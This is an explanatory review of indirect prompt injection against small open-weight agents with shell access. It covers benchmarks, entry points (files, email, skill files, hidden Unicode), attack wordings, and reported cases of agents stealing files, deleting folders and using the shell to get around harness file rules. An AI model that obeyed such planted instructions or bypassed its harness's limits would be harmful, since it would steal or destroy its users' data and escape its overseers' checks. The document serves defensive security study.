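# Prompt injection against small open-weight models that run as agents with file and shell access

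## Small models, agents and injected instructions

A language model is open-weight when its developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Small open-weight models, with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, run on a laptop or even a phone. People use them as agents by running them inside a program that lets them read files, call tools and execute commands on the owner's machine. Such an agent takes in text from many people besides its owner. If one of them writes an instruction into a file, web page or email, the agent may carry it out. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

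### What counts as small

No fixed parameter count separates small models from large ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough there to serve one user's agent. In 2025, that covered most models under 10 billion parameters. The limit has since risen slightly, and a 12-billion-parameter model now runs on a standard office laptop with 16 GB of memory, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Google fills out the middle with the Gemma 4 12B*. Models of 20 to 35 billion parameters need a stronger machine and serve as upper reference points.

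The small open-weight model families in use in late 2026 are Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 from Alibaba, Gemma 4 from Google DeepMind, Granite 4.2 from IBM, Ministral 3 from Mistral AI, LFM2.5 from Liquid AI and the older Llama 3.1 from Meta. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 13 small models from these families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 12 billion parameters.

A machine's memory limits which models it can run. The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. An 8-billion-parameter model such as Granite 4.2 8B, Ministral 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B therefore takes 16 GB at 16-bit precision and about 4 GB at 4 bits. Storing the weights at lower precision, called quantisation, makes it possible to run such a model on an ordinary laptop. For Gemma 4 12B, Google lists 26.7 GB at 16 bits and 6.7 GB at 4 bits, including an allowance for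 overhead. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) gives 7.65 GB for the 4-bit version, plus 0.28 GB for a context of 32,000 tokens (the text the model is working on).

A model's name can be misleading about its size. Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters but 5 billion in total, with the rest in large lookup tables, and it takes 2.9 GB at 4 bits. Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses only about 4 billion parameters to compute each token, but all 26 billion have to be in memory, so it belongs with the larger reference models.

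### Why people run agents on them

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* that the usual adopters of small open-weight models are organisations with tight budgets or strict data-privacy requirements, and that universities and small companies run them on local graphics cards. A local model sends no documents to a provider, works without a connection, and saves the agent a network round trip at every step.

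Cost matters more for agents than for chat, because an agent calls the model many times per task. The undefended agents that Xu and colleagues ran used an average of 28,000 tokens per task. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* puts the latency, energy use and computation of serving a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of those for a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters. That paper argues for small models, and the figure depends heavily on which models one compares, but few people dispute that smaller models take fewer resources to serve.

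Whether small models are good enough is less settled and depends on the task. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives scores on Tau2, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work with tools. On the retail part, the E2B, E4B and 12B models scored 34.6%, 67.1% and 77.6%, compared with 6.6% for the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter Gemma. On Terminal Bench Hard, whose tasks run in a command line, the same three models scored 3%, 8% and 18%, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 36%. The developer measured these scores itself, with the models' reasoning mode switched on. They suggest that small models are much better at short sequences of well-defined tool calls than at hard work in a shell.

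The 2025 survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* recommends using small models for agents by default and large ones only for difficult cases, including safety-critical judgement. An agent that runs entirely on a laptop has no large model to fall back on, so the small model has to handle any suspicious instruction it finds in a file.

### One turn of the loop

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps state across turns, pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, and changes its environment by calling tools. The model only takes in and produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, does everything else.

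For example, a user keeps the papers for a client project in one folder and asks the agent to summarize the folder. The harness gives the model three tools for listing a folder, reading a file, and running a shell command. A turn then goes as follows.

1. The harness assembles the prompt. It joins a system prompt with general instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request, and it labels each part with a role such as system or user.
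2. The model outputs a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names the listing tool and the path of the folder.
3. The harness parses the call and executes it. If the model has got the format wrong, the harness has nothing it can run, which is why developers train for this step. Gemma 4 and Granite 4.2, for instance, both come with support for tool calls.
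4. The harness adds the result, a list of file names, to the context under the role "tool" and sends the whole context back to the model.

The next turn starts from that longer context. The model outputs a tool call to read the first file, and the harness returns the file's contents. This cycle repeats until the model writes a summary instead of a tool call. The harness shows the summary to the user and stops.

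The problem starts at step 4. By the end of the task, the context holds the user's one-sentence request and several pages written by other people, all in a single stream of text. Role labels mark where each part came from, but nothing in how the model works forces it to treat the parts differently. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to this lack of a formal way to tell instructions from data.

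### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the attack. It showed that when an application retrieves outside text, an attacker can plant instructions in material the application is likely to retrieve, and so act on other people's systems without direct access to them. Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. They compared a model processing untrusted text to a computer running untrusted code.

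They observe that working offline does not protect a local agent, since an attacker can poison the personal files or documentation that the model retrieves. They also observe that the attacker may only have to state a goal rather than script the attack, because the model may work out the steps.

Now suppose that one file in the project folder, a page of meeting notes from an outside contractor, contains a line addressed to any AI assistant that reads it. In that line, the attacker claims that the assistant must upload the file containing the user's login credentials to an outside address before it summarizes anything. The user didn't ask for this and may never open the notes. The harness returns the notes to the model as it would any other file. If the model then outputs a call that uploads the credentials, which takes only one shell command, the harness executes it.

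Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get forbidden content from the model. The tests by Jaiswal and colleagues show how easily one name can end up covering both. They tested ten small models on 94 prompt-injection and 73 jailbreak scenarios, but they typed the prompts in directly and counted a response as vulnerable when it contained material that the model should have refused. An upload command, by contrast, contains no forbidden content and would be proper if the user had asked for it.

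### The threat model

Xu and colleagues describe a threat model that fits the project folder well. They assume that the user, the request, the tools and the tools' documentation are trustworthy. The attacker can place arbitrary text in the data that the tools return, such as a file, an email or a web page, and succeeds if the agent performs an action that serves the attacker's goal.

So the contractor can write anything in the notes but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's message, the harness or the model's weights. He may still know a lot about the system. Debenedetti and colleagues allow for attackers who know the user's name or the names of the agent's tools. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can also download a copy and practise attacks on it.

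These limits exclude several real dangers, including a user who attacks his own agent and a malicious tool provider who hides instructions in a tool's description. Chu lists the second among the attacks on agents. The success condition is also narrow. If the attacker's line led only to a misleading summary, Xu and colleagues would not count that as a breach of their defence's guarantee, although Greshake and colleagues treat manipulated summaries as a threat in their own right.

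### Three measures

Researchers score an agent with three numbers. The first is *benign utility*, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Suppose someone runs the task 100 times with a clean project folder and the agent produces a correct summary 80 times. Its benign utility is 80%.

The contractor's notes then go into the folder, and another 100 runs come out like this:

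| | Uploads the credentials | Does not upload |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct summary** | 15 | 55 |
| **No correct summary** | 10 | 20 |

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Here it is 25%, from the 15 runs that completed both tasks and the 10 that completed only the attacker's. *Utility under attack* is the share of user tasks completed while an injection is present. It is 70% if every correct summary counts. Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the run have no adversarial side effects, which excludes the 15 runs that did both and lowers the figure to 55%. When a paper reports only a success rate on the user's task, that rate may include runs in which the attack also succeeded.

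A low ASR means little by itself, because an agent that can hardly use its tools is also unlikely to complete an attacker's task. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B carried out the attacker's goal in only 63 of 929 attacked runs (6.8%), but it also completed only 17.5% of the ordinary tasks. Without any added defence, the 15 models they tested, including two larger reference models, averaged 59.4% for benign utility, 50.2% for utility under attack and 16.7% for ASR.

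### The AgentDojo benchmark

Those figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues that provides much of the evidence about small models. It simulates four workplaces. In each one, the agent gets a set of tools, invented data and a user task, such as paying a bill stored as a text file. The attacker has a different goal, such as having money sent to his account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace, which gave 629 cases in the first version.

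| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages, files) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The attacker's text goes where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and where the agent has to read it to do its task. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated workplace, such as whether money moved or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a further check, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as a user's request,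 to give a baseline for whether it can carry out the goal at all.

The version matters when comparing papers. Xu and colleagues used a later version with the same 97 user tasks but 949 pairs. They computed ASR on 929 of these, leaving out the 20 in which the attacker only wants a sentence in the agent's final answer. With 97 user tasks, one task changes benign utility by about one percentage point, so gaps of two or three points between models are weak evidence that one is better. The 949 pairs are also not independent trials, because each user task is paired with several attacker goals.

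The standard attack is a fixed message telling the agent that it must do the attacker's task before the user's own. The message isn't adapted to the particular model or defence, so a determined attacker could probably achieve a higher ASR than one measured with it. Models have also become much better at the ordinary tasks. In 2024 every model that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, solved fewer than 66% of them without an attack. Xu and colleagues measured 90.7% for Qwen3.5-4B, a model that fits on a laptop. The comparison is loose because the version changed, but small models are probably now capable enough for these tasks to be a fair test.

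AgentDojo's main gap for this subject is that none of its four environments has a shell. An attacker who wants the agent to do more than write a sentence in its answer has to work through tools built for specific purposes, such as email, payments or bookings. The agent in the project folder, by contrast, can run any command its user could.

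## Where injected text enters and what file and shell access lets it do

Most agent harnesses give the model a shell, a tool that takes a line of text and runs it as a command on the owner's machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes six major harnesses, all of which have a shell. A harness's built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations, such as reading or searching a file, and the agent uses the shell for everything else. OpenClaw, a popular harness for personal assistants, lets the user choose any model that supports tool calls, so an 8-billion-parameter model gets the same shell as a large one.

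### Why developers give agents a shell

Agents often get more done with a shell. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of connecting the same models to business software. A terminal agent had a command line and a folder for its own files, and called the software's programming interface (API). A web agent clicked through the software's pages in a browser. A tool-use agent had 7 to 83 ready-made tools, depending on the software. Each agent attempted 729 tasks in IT support, code hosting and business administration, and completed the following shares.

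| Model | Terminal | Web | Tool-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.1% | 25.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 54.5% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% | 68.9% | 37.1% |

With Gemma, a task cost about 4 cents through the terminal and 20 cents through the browser. The tool-use agent cost less than one cent per task but failed three tasks in four.

Much of its trouble came from gaps in the catalogue, which had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 IT-support tasks. Bechard and colleagues also gave two Claude models a single generic tool that could send any request to the software's API, but no shell or files. With that tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% through the terminal and 32.9% with the catalogue. So the benefit comes mostly from being able to make any request, and a developer who only needs to automate one web service could get it without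 a shell. On a personal computer, where the work consists of searching, converting and moving files, the shell is the closest equivalent to that generic tool.

Bechard and colleagues tested no model below 27 billion parameters. When the weaker Gemma-4-31B replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the terminal agent's success rate fell by 31 points, while the tool-use agent's fell by 14. A 4-billion-parameter model might therefore gain less from a shell, or nothing. The study measured capability and cost and included no attacks.

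### The entry points

An attacker can inject instructions through any text that the harness adds to the context and that someone other than the user can influence. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, compared 16 such places in one harness. They worded each of 35 attacker goals in 13 ways and planted every version in each place, both as plain text and inside a file of the proper format, for a total of 14,560 runs. The tools for sending email, moving money and executing commands were dummies that only recorded the call.

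The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of all runs, according to a program that checked the logs against fixed rules. The rates for nine of the 16 places were as follows.

| Where the attacker's text was | As plain text | In a real file |
|---|---|---|
| Code comment | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Configuration file | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Hidden Unicode characters | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Log file | 2.4% | 2.4% |
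| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Email headers | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Skill file | 14.3% | 16.0% |

Each rate comes from 455 runs of a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not small. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing entry points than for estimating how often a small model would fail. Chance alone moves a rate near 5% by about one percentage point, so gaps of two or three points between rows are weak evidence of a real difference.

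The rates also mix two kinds of goal. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to write a certain phrase in its answer, and a second language model that read the logs counted 35.7% of those runs as successes. The other 32 goals required an action, and it counted 2.5% of those runs as successes. Wording mattered about as much as location. Attacks that falsely described the user's task as finished succeeded in 16.6% of the plain-text runs, compared with 5.5% for the instruction alone.

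#### Project files

Anyone who contributes to a shared folder or a public code repository can add text for the agent to read. The text can be in a document, a code comment, a configuration file or the project's README. It can even be in a file's name, which the agent reads when it lists the folder.

The user may not be able to see injected text, because some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but can still reach the model when a program extracts a file's text. Ying and colleagues got no successes with such characters in plain text but 116 in 455 runs with real files, so a test that used only plain text would have missed the problem. At least 77 of the 116 successes were tool calls with the arguments the attacker wanted, since only 39 of the 455 runs had a goal that required no action.

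#### Command output

When an agent runs a program, the harness returns whatever the program prints to the model, including error messages, test results and installation progress. An outsider who wrote the program or supplied its input can influence that text. Logs carry the same risk, since a server typically records part of every request strangers send. A user who inspects the project folder before starting the agent can't find this kind of injection, because the text doesn't exist until the program runs.

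#### Fetched pages

An agent that looks up an error message or installation instructions will read documentation, forum answers and bug reports, often on sites where anyone can post. An attacker can plant instructions on such a page and wait for an agent to read it, without knowing who the victim will be. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports, some of which describe agents following instructions planted in web pages and GitHub issues.

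#### Email

Email gives an attacker the most direct route to a particular person. The attacker needs only that person's email address and can choose when the message arrives. If the agent checks the inbox on a schedule, it may read the message when nobody is watching.

#### Skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to teach an agent a particular job, such as editing presentations. The harness puts the skill's name and a short description in the system prompt, and the agent opens the full instructions when a task seems to need them. Many users download skills written by strangers.

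Skills are a special problem because they are instructions the agent is supposed to follow. A rule that tool output never contains valid instructions would make them useless. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 202 injection-task pairs using 23 skills. Some injections were plainly destructive. Others requested actions that would be reasonable in the right setting, such as backing up a document to a server, but the server belonged to the attacker.

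The ambiguous injections succeeded least often with Claude Haiku 4.5 (41.0% of runs) and most often with Gemini 3 Flash (79.0%). Success rates for the plainly harmful ones ranged from 8.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. A system prompt rule forbidding the action lowered the average success rate of the ambiguous injections from 46.8% to 26.1% across three of the models.

Hiding the harmful step in a script raised success further, from 53.8% to 71.8% for the ambiguous injections, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. Schmotz and colleagues tested only GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so they give no figure for small open-weight models. But smaller models also have difficulty telling a good instruction from a bad one in a skill.

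#### Tool descriptions

When a user installs third-party tools, the harness puts the third party's descriptions of them in the prompt. Instructions hidden there reach the model in every session, even if the agent never calls the tool. Ying and colleagues did not include tool descriptions among their 16 places. The closest measurement is from Schmotz and colleagues, who let the attacker add one sentence to a skill's description as well as to its instructions. This raised the average success rate across three models by more than ten percentage points.

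### What a shell adds to a fixed set of tools

Suppose an agent has only a payment tool with fields for a recipient and an amount. An attacker who controls the agent can send money to the wrong person but can't delete a photo or copy a password. Because each field has a defined meaning, the harness's developer can also write a rule that the recipient must be on a list.

A shell tool accepts any string as a command, so an agent can use it to read a file, change it, send it to another computer, install a program or delete a folder. The operating system runs each command with the user's permissions. If those permissions allow a folder to be deleted, the system deletes it, because it has no way to check whether the user wanted that.

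A shell also shortens an attack. With separate tools, stealing a file may take one call to find it, another to read it and a third to send it, and the model could stop following the injected instructions at any point. A shell lets the agent combine several steps in one command, so the model only has to follow those instructions once.

Restrictions on an agent's other tools don't apply to the shell. Zhong and colleagues found 77 public reports in which an agent used the shell to get around a harness's file rules. For example, when a harness blocked an agent from reading a file with the built-in tool, the agent printed the file with an ordinary shell command. Some harnesses check commands against a list of forbidden patterns, but the list can miss harmful commands because many different commands can delete the same file, and a harmless-looking command can start a harmful program.

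A fixed set of tools can allow an agent to do more than it appears to. On 12 of the IT-support tasks, the tool-use agents that Bechard and colleagues tested had no tool that returned the data they needed, so they used another tool to create a script on the server, and the script ran with the full rights of their account. Bechard and colleagues conclude that the account's permissions matter more than the form of the tool. A shell that runs as the user, like the one in the project folder example, is much more dangerous than one that runs under a restricted account or in a sandbox that limits the files and network a command can reach.

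### Theft, destruction and persistence

An attacker with shell access can do three kinds of damage, which differ in what the attack requires and whether the victim notices.

To steal data, an attacker needs a way to read it and a way to send it out. The most valuable files are often tiny, such as a password file or the private key for logging in to another machine, so sending them takes only a moment. The originals stay in place, so the user may never find out. A user who does discover the theft can replace a stolen key but can't take back a stolen document. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because an agent with a shell and a network connection can send documents anywhere.

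An agent can delete or overwrite files without network access. The user usually notices soon, but whether they can recover the files depends on their backups. In one ransomware-like attack from the benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, the injected instructions are to encrypt the user's documents, send the password to the attacker and delete the originals.

Persistence means the attacker's influence outlasts the session. An agent with a shell can change a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, schedule a command to run every minute, or add the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login. Closing the agent or deleting the poisoned email does not undo these changes. The attacker can also persist without touching the operating system, by having the agent insert a weakness into the user's code or add a malicious package to the project's dependencies.

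An injected instruction can also persist in the agent's own notes. Bechard and colleagues let a terminal agent save what it had learned in a folder and reread it in later tasks. The agent wrote 38 such files, and many tasks became cheaper. But if an injected instruction gets into a note, the agent will find it in a later session among its own records, where it looks more trustworthy than it would in a stranger's email. Bechard and colleagues therefore recommend treating these files as untrusted input.

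### Attack success with a single shell tool

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks succeed when the agent has only a shell. The agents could run one command per turn, though a command could join several steps. They worked in an isolated container on 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug, organizing files or setting up a server. The researchers wrote 56 attacks in five categories: data theft, unauthorized changes to data, gaining extra access rights, system sabotage and malicious software packages. They planted the attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and command output.

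The study ran 19 models, including four small open-weight ones, without any defence, for a total of 26,220 attacked runs. GPT-4o-mini read each log and judged whether the injection had changed what the agent did or decided to do. A separate program looked for concrete evidence, such as a changed credential file. On average across the models, GPT-4o-mini judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised, and the program found evidence in 15.4%.

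| Model | Compromised (judge) | Compromised (program) | Tasks completed without attack (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.7% | 11.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4% | 6.9% | 65.0% |

The four small models average about 20%, close to the average for all 19 models. The gap between the two columns of attack results is widest for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest agent. Nguyen and colleagues checked a sample of the cases where judge and program disagreed and mostly found partial compliance, where an agent adopted the attacker's goal or began to act on it but did not produce the intended result. Such a run gains the attacker little but still shows that the model accepted the instruction.

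Three people labelled a sample of runs, and the judge missed 24 of the 60 that they considered compromised. It also wrongly marked some runs as compromised, which partly offset the misses. Overall, the judge marked 23.7% of the sample as compromised, compared with 27.9% for the people, so the true average is probably somewhat higher than 19.6%.

The judge counted open refusals in at most 1.0% of runs for any model. In most of the other runs, the agent carried on with the user's task rather than obeying the injected text. The count may also understate how often agents noticed the attack. Human annotators marked 34 of 211 runs as cases where the agent recognized the injection and declined it, although their sample included runs with defences and an extra share of difficult cases. In the DeepSeek Harness assessment, by contrast, the rule-based program classed 68.4% of runs as refusals. The two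 studies used different models, harnesses and ways of counting refusals, so their refusal rates aren't directly comparable.

Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded in 51.6% of runs on a technical-writing task and in 4.6% on an image-processing task. Nguyen and colleagues also took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial harnesses with more structured tools. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again.

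That result doesn't prove that the commercial harnesses are safer, because any set of past successes will contain some lucky ones that fail when repeated. Some of the models also worked poorly in the new harnesses. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the user's tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, and its poor performance probably made the attacks fail more often too. None of the models in this part of the study was a small open-weight one.

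### An agent that read the owner's email

Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) describes an attack on a small open-weight model running as an agent with file and shell access. The author installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, with a new copy of Linux, a throwaway Gmail account and some fake documents. He ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on an ageing gaming PC, partly for privacy, because the assistant would handle sensitive information. He also installed a program that let the agent use Gmail from the command line.

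Every five minutes, a scheduled job prompted the agent to find an unread email, read it and summarize it. To attack the agent, the author emailed the account from an unfamiliar address and asked the agent to find some bank details and send them back.

1. The scheduled job started the agent, which ran the command to fetch the unread email. The harness returned the author's message as the command's output.
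2. The model's reasoning log shows that it took up the request in the message instead of only summarizing it.
3. The agent listed the contents of the Documents folder and picked out a file whose name suggested a bank statement.
4. It used the Gmail program to send that file to the author as an attachment.

The email contained only a plain request. The agent worked out which file to use, what commands to run and how to send a reply, much as Greshake and colleagues had predicted.

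The author sent two more emails. One asked the agent to delete the whole Documents folder, supposedly to hide a birthday surprise, and the agent did so. The other asked it to download and run a script to solve an unspecified computer problem. The agent did, and the script filled the machine with random folders and files. A real attacker's script could have set up permanent remote access. Qwen3 raised no concern about any of the three ordinary emails, including the first, which led to a theft.

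He repeated the tests with a few inexpensive commercial models. GPT-4o-mini also sent the bank statement and executed commands. GPT-5-Nano read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before continuing. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Flash would not delete files or run scripts without confirmation. They searched for the financial documents, but he reached a usage limit before he could see whether the models would send them.

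This is a demonstration by one person on one system. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so there is no basis for estimating a success rate, and it doesn't compare Qwen3 with other small models. The set-up may also have made the attack easier, because nothing on the machine identified the agent's owner and the model had little basis for judging whether the email came from him. Still, the attack needed no technical skill, and the task was one people commonly give an assistant.

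### Losses without an attacker

An agent can delete a folder without being attacked. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. In 130 of the reports, one cause was that the model took an action that didn't match what the user wanted. Prompt injection was a cause in 21.

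Some of the accidents look like sabotage. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which the shell reads as the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. Others deleted files the user had asked them to archive or rename. Of the reports on incidents and demonstrated attacks that say whether the data could be recovered, 40% describe a permanent loss of some or all of it.

To tell an accident from an attack, someone has to trace the harmful command back through the agent's log and see whether it came from a mistake in carrying out the user's request or from text that someone else wrote. The agent's own account is a poor guide, because in 68% of the cases where its reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

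The 21 cases don't show how common attacks are, because people report what they notice, such as a deleted folder, and may never notice a stolen password. Most of the reports also concern commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which usually run much larger models. Small models are probably more accident-prone, since they do poorly on difficult shell tasks, but Zhong and colleagues did not break the reports down by model size.

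## Which capabilities an attack needs from the model

An injected instruction does nothing until an agent acts on it. In the project folder example, the agent has to open the contractor's notes, take the line about the credentials as something it should do, and output a working upload command. If any of these three steps fails, so does the attack. The attack success rate is therefore a product:

ASR = P(reach) × P(adopt given reach) × P(complete given adopt)

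An agent *reaches* the planted text when the harness adds that text to the model's context. It *adopts* the instruction when it starts to treat the attacker's goal as part of its own task, and it *completes* the action when the attacker gets the intended result. Each factor is the share of runs that pass a step, out of those that passed the previous one. If 90 of 100 runs reach the text, 45 of those adopt the instruction and 9 of those complete the action, the ASR is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9%.

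The following numbers are invented. They compare a model that readily follows injected instructions but uses tools poorly with one that follows them less readily but uses tools well. They then show the first model after it has been trained to use tools well.

| Invented model | Reach | Adopt | Complete | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous, clumsy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 7% |
| More sceptical, competent | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 38% |
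| Credulous, after tool training | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 58% |

The competent model rejects far more injected instructions than the clumsy one, yet its attack success rate (ASR) is about five times as high. The competent model would have to adopt fewer than one in ten of the instructions it reads to match the clumsy model's 7%. The clumsy model's ASR also stays low only until its tool use improves.

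To reach the injected text, the model must be able to read long inputs and keep working on a task. Whether it adopts the injected instructions depends on how it follows instructions. To complete the attack, it must make valid tool calls, write correct commands and often carry out several steps in a row. Reasoning before acting can affect both whether the model adopts the instructions and whether it completes the attack. Users want all of these abilities in an agent, so a developer can't remove them to stop attacks.

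### Reaching the planted text

An agent that stops after two files, or reads only the first lines of a long document, may never see an instruction placed later in the material, but it will probably also write a poor summary.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, separated attacks that the agent never encountered from those it encountered but didn't follow. He gave GPT-4o-mini 20 scenarios, each solvable in three tool calls, and varied which of the first five calls returned the injected instruction.

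| Call with the planted text | Not reached | Reached, not followed | Attack succeeded | Success among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The attack success rate fell from 60% with the injected text at the first call to 10% at the third, mainly because 18 runs reached the text at the first call and only 7 at the third. The model may also have become less likely to follow the injected text, but seven runs are too few to tell. The agent usually finished the task before reaching the fourth or fifth call.

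Rashidi inferred whether the agent had reached the injected text from the number of tool calls it made. This inference can be wrong when an agent calls the tools in an unexpected order, as happened in one scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0% at every position, partly because it resisted and partly because it made fewer tool calls.

In their shell benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps on clean tasks tended to have a higher attack success rate (a correlation of about 0.50). Agents that take more steps usually read more text, which could explain part of the correlation, but not all of it, because longer runs of the same model were no more likely to end in a compromise. The correlation could also be partly chance, since it is based on about 15 models.

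It also matters whether the user's task requires the agent to read the text that contains the injection. WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, hides some injections in the descriptions of reported software issues. In its standard version, the user asks the agent to post a specified comment on the issue, which the agent can do without reading the description. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces this with a task in which the right comment depends on the description.

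Researchers can also check directly whether the planted text reached the model. *GRAD* (2026) reports this check for 70 attacked runs of DeepSeek Flash on AgentDojo. The text reached the model in all 70 runs, but only one attack succeeded, so the low attack success rate of 1.4% came from the later steps of the attack.

### Adopting the instruction

Developers train models to find requests in their context and carry them out. Injected instructions exploit that training. *IterInject* (2026) found signs in Qwen3.5-27B that injected instructions work through the same internal pathway as ordinary ones.

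A model can follow an injected instruction even when it recognizes that the instruction didn't come from the user. *ASPI* (2026) labels an agent "confused" if it treats the injected instruction as part of the user's request, and "persuaded" if it notices that the instruction is unusual or comes from outside but follows it anyway because the text claims authority or necessity. A model that reads more carefully should be confused less often, but it may still be persuaded, since a plausible reason only works on a model that understands it.

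A strong agent can follow injected instructions and still complete the user's task. In the shell benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues judged 26.3% of GPT-5's attacked runs to be compromised, although it completed the user's task in 94.3% of them. Its logs suggest that it often carried out the injected instructions because it took them for prerequisites of the task. A user who looked only at the finished work would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

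Wording also affects adoption. Rashidi placed the injected text in the first tool result and measured an ASR against GPT-4o-mini of 25% for a plain request, 60% for one that claimed authority and 75% for one that told the model it was now in a special data-relay mode. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, and the difference between the plain and authoritative wording was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

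More capable models are not necessarily more likely to follow injected instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition to attack commercial agents. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.3% against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the models, robustness depended more on the model family and how its developer had trained it than on capability. A model can therefore follow its user's instructions well and still rarely follow injected ones, if its developer trains for both.

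### Completing the action

An agent that has adopted an instruction must still write it as a tool call that the harness can parse. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, tested this with ten trivial tasks unrelated to security. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 12B produced valid calls on all ten. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced none because it wrote free text instead.

A model can also be good at one format and poor at another. Without a defence, Granite 4.2 8B carried out the attacker's goal in 296 of 929 AgentDojo runs (31.9%). Xu and colleagues then ran it with DRIFT, a defence that requires the model to write a plan and a checklist, which code uses to check its later tool calls. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 4.7% of the user's tasks under attack. They attribute the absence of successful attacks to the agent's inaction, so the result gives little evidence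 about how well DRIFT would protect a working agent.

#### Writing correct commands

To use a shell, the agent also has to get the program, options and file path right. The attacker can do some of this work by putting the exact command in the planted text, so that the model only has to copy it. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim's files are organised has to leave more to the model. In the OpenClaw demonstration, for instance, Qwen3-8B itself found the bank statement and worked out how to send it.

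Xu and colleagues tested on AgentDojo whether naming the tools to call makes an attack more successful. Against eight models, the standard attack succeeded in 1,258 of 7,432 runs (16.9%), and a version that also named the tools succeeded in 1,304 (17.5%). Choosing the right tool was evidently not much of an obstacle for these models, but AgentDojo's tools have descriptive names and fixed fields, and composing a shell command is harder than using them.

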